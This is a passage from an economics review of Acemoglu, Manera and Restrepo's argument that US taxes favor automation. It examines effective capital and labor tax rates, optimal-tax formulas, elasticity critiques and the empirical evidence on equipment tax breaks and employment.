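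These estimates are not directly comparable with the paper's. The Congressional Research Service uses the statutory corporate rate and includes firms' deductions for the inflation part of interest, which make debt cheaper. It also uses a lower tax on shareholders, so fully expensed, equity-financed software faces 7.8 percent, compared with 15 percent in the paper. But the rules that produced the paper's 5 percent, full expensing and a 21 percent statutory rate, are both in force again. On the Congressional Research Service's figures, 5 percent is now a little high.

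Other official analyses find changes in the same direction. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026), the law lowers the user cost of capital through 2034, mainly because of full expensing. The Joint Committee on Taxation found similar effects on capital. The Congressional Budget Office also expects the law to raise interest rates, partly by adding to federal debt. Higher interest rates are not a tax, but they would offset some of the reduction in the user cost.

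The restored deductions were still in force in June 2026. Some large companies may not keep the full benefit, because deducting research costs at once can change how much they owe under the corporate alternative minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (June 2026).

Anyone who updates the paper's calculation will need to be careful with the average corporate rate. The Tax Foundation explains that companies may report unusually low tax payments in the first years of the new law because they are taking deductions early. Under full expensing, these low payments would not affect the paper's rate for equity-financed equipment. But if they pushed the measured average below the bondholder rate of 16.84 percent, the formula would show a tax on debt-financed equipment in C corporations, even though these companies still deduct interest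 at 21 percent.

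## Do the estimates show that the tax code favors automation?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo say a tax code favors automation if it taxes labor more heavily and capital more lightly than the rates that would raise the same revenue while leaving households as well off as possible. Testing this requires accurate estimates of both actual rates and a way to work out what they should be.

### Other measures of the tax on capital

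Most other estimates of the capital rate are higher. The Congressional Budget Office published effective rates in 2014 that exceed the paper's 10 percent, and Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons. The office ignored bonus depreciation because Congress might not extend it, and it used the statutory corporate rate instead of the average tax that corporations pay. Congress did extend the bonus, which supports the lower estimate on this point. The bonus also affects the estimate more than the choice of tax rate does. For the equity-financed seven-year machine in the earlier examples, using the statutory rate adds about 3 percentage points to the effective rate, and then ignoring a 50 percent bonus adds another 7.

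The difference is larger for measures that divide all taxes on capital by all capital income. Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* that the US rate fell from more than 40 percent in the 1960s to 25 percent in 2018. They count corporate, property and wealth taxes and a small part of the personal income tax. Their capital income includes corporate profits after depreciation, housing rents (including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves) and a quarter of the income of unincorporated businesses.

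An average tax rate of 25 percent on capital is compatible with a rate of 5 percent on new equipment because the average covers much more than new equipment. It includes property tax on houses, which doesn't affect the cost of a robot. It also covers office buildings, as well as machines that firms bought under less generous tax rules. And it includes tax on profits above the normal return, which companies still pay under full expensing.

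Suppose the normal return is 5 percent and a company buys $1,000 of equipment. Deducting the full price immediately at a 21 percent tax rate saves the company $210. If a patent lets the investment pay back $1,250 a year later, the company owes $262.50 in tax. With 5 percent interest, the earlier saving is worth $220.50 by then, so the government gains $42, about 17 percent of the $250 profit. The average tax rate on the company's profits is therefore well above zero, even though a machine that earns only the normal return bears no corporate tax.

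A firm deciding whether to automate one more task is usually considering a machine that is barely worth buying, so the lower figure is the right one for the paper's question. The 25 percent average better measures how much tax owners of capital pay overall.

European countries also tax labor more heavily than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculate average rates of 37.0 percent on labor and 19.6 percent on capital for the European Union in 2023. The gap ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. They measure capital income before depreciation, which makes the capital rate lower than it would be under Bachas and colleagues' definition.

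The Tax Foundation, which advocates full expensing, disputes that the US taxes capital lightly. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* replies to a later report by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. It cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman in which the average tax rate on capital exceeded the rate on labor through the 20th century and was only slightly lower by 2018. Average rates don't show how heavily the US taxes a new machine.

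Watson also argues that expensing merely treats machines like wages, which firms already deduct immediately. That is true of the firm's own tax, but a large gap remains between the effective rates on labor and capital because of the taxes individuals pay. Workers pay income and payroll tax on their wages, while shareholders pay about 15 percent on the return from a machine, and the owner of an equity-financed pass-through business pays no further tax.

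### When is a gap a bias?

Taxing labor and capital at equal rates is not necessarily best, because a tax does more damage the more it reduces how much people work or save. Economists measure this response with the supply elasticity, the percentage change in the labor or capital supplied when the share of income kept after tax rises by 1 percent.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive these formulas for the optimal rates on capital (τk) and labor (τl):

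τk / (1 − τk) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/εk

τl / (1 − τl) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/εl − ρ / (1 + μ)

The supply elasticities are εk and εl, and μ is the welfare lost, beyond the dollar itself, in raising one more dollar of revenue. The labor market wedge, ρ, is the gap between the hourly wage and the least a worker would accept for an hour of work. This wedge keeps employment too low even without taxes, so it lowers the optimal tax on labor. Acemoglu and colleagues set ρ at 0.15 because studies of people who lose their jobs find long-run earnings losses of 5 to 25 percent.

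Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo use elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor. The paper does not report μ, but a value of about 0.309 reproduces both of its optimal rates. With that value, μ / (1 + μ) is 0.236. For capital, dividing this by 0.65 gives 0.363, which corresponds to an optimal tax rate of 26.65 percent. For labor, dividing it by 0.7 gives 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the wedge leaves 0.223, which corresponds to an optimal rate of 18.22 percent. The actual rates in the 2010s were 10 percent on capital and 25.5 percent on labor.

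By the same formulas, raising another dollar from labor at its actual tax rate costs households about 45 cents beyond the dollar itself, and raising it from capital at its actual rate costs about 8 cents. Without any labor market wedge, the labor figure would still be 32 cents, so the finding of bias does not depend on the wedge. However, the finding assumes that capital faces the rate for new equipment. If capital faced a 25 percent rate instead, raising another dollar from it would cost 28 cents, and without the wedge there would be little bias left.

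In the model, moving to the optimal tax rates raises employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The welfare gain is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because the additional work takes time and effort.

The range of automated tasks shrinks by 4.1 percent. Firms in the model automate a task whenever a machine is cheaper than a worker, so machines save almost nothing on the tasks that were only just worth automating. Giving those tasks back to people therefore reduces output very little, and it is worth doing if taxes have already pushed employment too low.

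If Congress could not change the rates on labor and capital, the best policy in the model would be a separate tax of about 10 percent on machines that do the marginal tasks. This would raise employment by 1.14 percent. Zwick and the economist Lawrence Katz, who both wrote comments on the paper, doubt that tax authorities could identify those machines. Acemoglu agreed at the conference that the idea needed more thought, but pointed out that optimal rates on labor and capital would make such a tax unnecessary.

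### How elastic is the supply of capital?

Most criticism at the conference was about the elasticity of 0.65. Zwick called it nonstandard, since economists usually think capital responds more than labor, and cited estimates of 6 to 14 by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro. Robert Hall, who helped develop the user cost method, pointed to theoretical work in which the elasticity is infinite. He suggested that the optimal capital tax rate would then be around 10 percent, although the paper's formula gives zero.

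The formulas also show how high the elasticity would have to be for the bias to disappear. These break-even values are calculated from the paper's inputs:

| Assumptions | Capital rate of 10 percent | Capital rate of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's baseline | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Labor elasticity of 0.46 instead of 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Capital market wedge of 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

House and Shapiro's estimates would imply that the US taxes capital too heavily. But they studied how investment responded to a temporary bonus, and firms have a strong reason to rush purchases before a tax break expires. The formula requires the long-run response of saving to a permanent tax change. Acemoglu made a similar distinction when he replied to Hall that capital may be very elastic for a single firm but much less so for the whole economy.

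The 0.65 elasticity of capital supply comes from studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia, which found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. The Danish study also used a model to project long-run responses, and got 0.58 for the wealthy and 1.15 for the very wealthy, or 1.9 for the very wealthy with a higher assumed rate of return. Hall argued that the elasticity should reflect the behavior of wealthy people because they supply most of the capital. If so, 0.65 is probably too low, and a value between 1 and 2 is more plausible. Katz added that capital moves easily between countries, which raises the elasticity further, and that labor supply may be less elastic than the paper assumes.

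Zwick also objected that the model includes frictions in the labor market but none in the capital market, where lenders' limited information can keep good projects from getting funds. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the tax deduction for interest more than makes up for such frictions. They also ran the model with a capital market wedge as large as the one for labor. The next table shows this and other robustness checks from their appendix.

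| Change from the baseline | Optimal capital rate | Optimal labor rate | Employment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.65 percent | 18.22 percent | 4.02 percent |
| Capital elasticity of 1 | 20.83 percent | 20.97 percent | 2.18 percent |
| Capital market wedge of 0.15 | 21.98 percent | 20.23 percent | 2.98 percent |
| Labor market wedge halved | 24.27 percent | 19.24 percent | 3.50 percent |
| All investment equity-financed | 27.17 percent | 18.88 percent | 3.64 percent |
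| Current labor rate of 33.5 percent | 31.20 percent | 23.98 percent | 6.07 percent |

With a capital elasticity of 1, the optimal tax rates on labor and capital are nearly equal and the employment gain is about half as large. The conclusion that labor should be taxed less than capital is therefore more sensitive to the assumed elasticity than the conclusion that the current gap is too wide.

Each run changes only one assumption, which makes the result look more robust than it is. An elasticity above 1.5 and a capital market wedge of 0.15 are both plausible, and together they would have eliminated the bias at the 10 percent rate of the 2010s. At today's rate of roughly 5 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed 2 for the combination to eliminate it.

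Katz's last objection is about the trend. Research by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers suggests that American workers have lost bargaining power, which would have shrunk the labor market wedge and might have offset the falling tax on capital. But by the formulas above, the wedge would have had to fall all the way from 0.15 to about 0.02 to keep the difference in cost between the two taxes where it was in 2000.

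### The cost of a job

Acemoglu and colleagues also use the model to compare two tax cuts that lose the same amount of revenue. Cutting the tax rate on capital from 20 to 10 percent, as happened between 2000 and the 2010s, raises employment by 1.01 percent at a cost of $162,851 per job. Cutting the rate on labor from 25.5 to 21.09 percent instead raises employment by 3.56 percent at a cost of $45,954 per job.

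Automation explains only a little of this difference. The labor tax cut lets workers keep 5.9 percent more of each dollar of compensation, which alone would raise employment by about 4 percent with an elasticity of 0.7. The comparison mainly shows that cutting labor taxes is a more direct way to raise employment.

The dollar amounts are also not estimates of what Congress spent. The model has a single tax rate for all capital, but bonus depreciation applied mainly to equipment and software, and it delayed much of the tax revenue instead of giving it up.

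### Does cheaper capital displace workers?

At the conference, the economist Olivier Blanchard regretted that the paper offered so little direct evidence that taxes affect automation. Several studies have looked at what happens to workers when a tax break makes equipment cheaper. An increase in employment would not by itself contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, because capital tax cuts raise employment in their model too. But employment in the model rises much less than capital, which grows by 5.64 percent in response to the cuts between 2000 and the 2010s.

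In a 2020 study, Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato compared US counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained less. As Acemoglu and colleagues report the results, investment rose 3.3 percent more and employment 2 percent more in the counties whose industries gained a lot, with no difference in wages.

Garrett, Ohrn, Suárez Serrato and two other economists then studied confidential census data on manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) compared the third of plants that benefited most from bonus depreciation with the rest. Plants benefit most when their equipment would otherwise be written off slowly for tax purposes. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began. By 2011, capital had risen by 7.8 percent and employment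 by 9.5 percent at the favored plants, relative to the others. Employment of production workers, who operate the machines, rose by 11.5 percent. Average earnings and productivity did not rise.

Curtis and colleagues conclude that equipment and production workers are complements, and that tax breaks for capital have not made demand for labor inefficiently low. Their study is the strongest evidence against the paper's account of automation, but the national effect could be much smaller than 9.5 percent, because favored plants may have hired people who would otherwise have worked at other plants. The study also covers manufacturing equipment of all kinds, and a tax break could increase employment on average while subsidizing some machines that replace people.

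The result also does not show that the tax rates themselves are right. The optimal-tax formulas depend on supply elasticities and the labor market wedge, not on whether machines replace workers. If Curtis and colleagues are correct, labor taxes may still be too high relative to capital taxes, but the harm would come from discouraging work rather than from excessive automation.

The type of equipment may matter, because computers may replace routine office work even if a new machine tool needs an operator. *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, a 2019 paper by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang, examines state tax incentives and firms' purchases of computers. Zwick reports that in the paper, firms that bought more equipment because of the incentives employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The loss of routine jobs is the kind of displacement that Acemoglu and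 colleagues have in mind.

Tax cuts can also reduce labor's share of income without any firm replacing its workers. *Corporate Tax Cuts and the Decline in the Manufacturing Labor Share* (Kaymak and Schott, 2023) examines wealthy countries between 1981 and 2007. A corporate tax rate 10 points lower was associated with a manufacturing labor share 3.6 points lower, or 1.8 points lower after allowing for each country's own trend. By these estimates, tax cuts account for 31 to 60 percent of the decline in the manufacturing labor share. Kaymak and Schott argue that lower taxes help firms that already use a lot of capital take business from more labor-intensive competitors. In their model of US manufacturing, cutting the effective corporate rate from 50 to 20 percent lowers the labor share by 12.6 points, about half the actual decline.

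For the economy as a whole, Kaymak and Schott associate a 10-point cut in the corporate tax rate with a fall of 1.0 to 1.2 points in the labor share. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a 10-point cut in the effective capital tax rate lowers the labor share by 0.3 points. The two tax rates are different, and a correlation across countries may reflect other changes, but the model does not seem to exaggerate the effect on the labor share.

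The most recent evidence concerns the 2017 tax law, which cut the top rate for C corporations from 35 to 21 percent and gave owners of S corporations a smaller cut. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records to compare C corporations with S corporations of similar size in the same industries. Investment and employment grew more at the C corporations. Earnings rose only for the best-paid tenth of workers within each firm, and 87 percent of the total income gains went to the top tenth of earners.

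Both kinds of company could use full expensing, so this comparison tests the rate cut and provides little evidence about expensing. The paper's formulas imply that the rate cut should not have made fully expensed, equity-financed equipment cheaper. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the tax cut also worked by leaving firms with more cash, an effect that effective tax rates do not measure.

### The estimates in the debate over AI

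Bastani and colleagues cite the US estimates but study how government budgets would change if AI shifted income from heavily taxed labor to lightly taxed capital. They take the pace of automation as given, so their results do not depend on whether taxes caused it. In their main scenario for the EU, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output if public services keep up with demand. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital.

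Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer a reason for excessive automation that does not depend on the tax code. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the savings, but the lost spending by those workers also hurts its competitors. In their model, a tax on each automated task changes the outcome, but a tax on profits does not.

Firms in the model deduct the whole cost of AI before paying the profit tax. This is full expensing, so the tax cancels out for the same reason as in Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas. If firms had to spread those deductions over several years, a profit tax would make automation more expensive, so the model's result does not rule out using higher capital taxes to slow automation.
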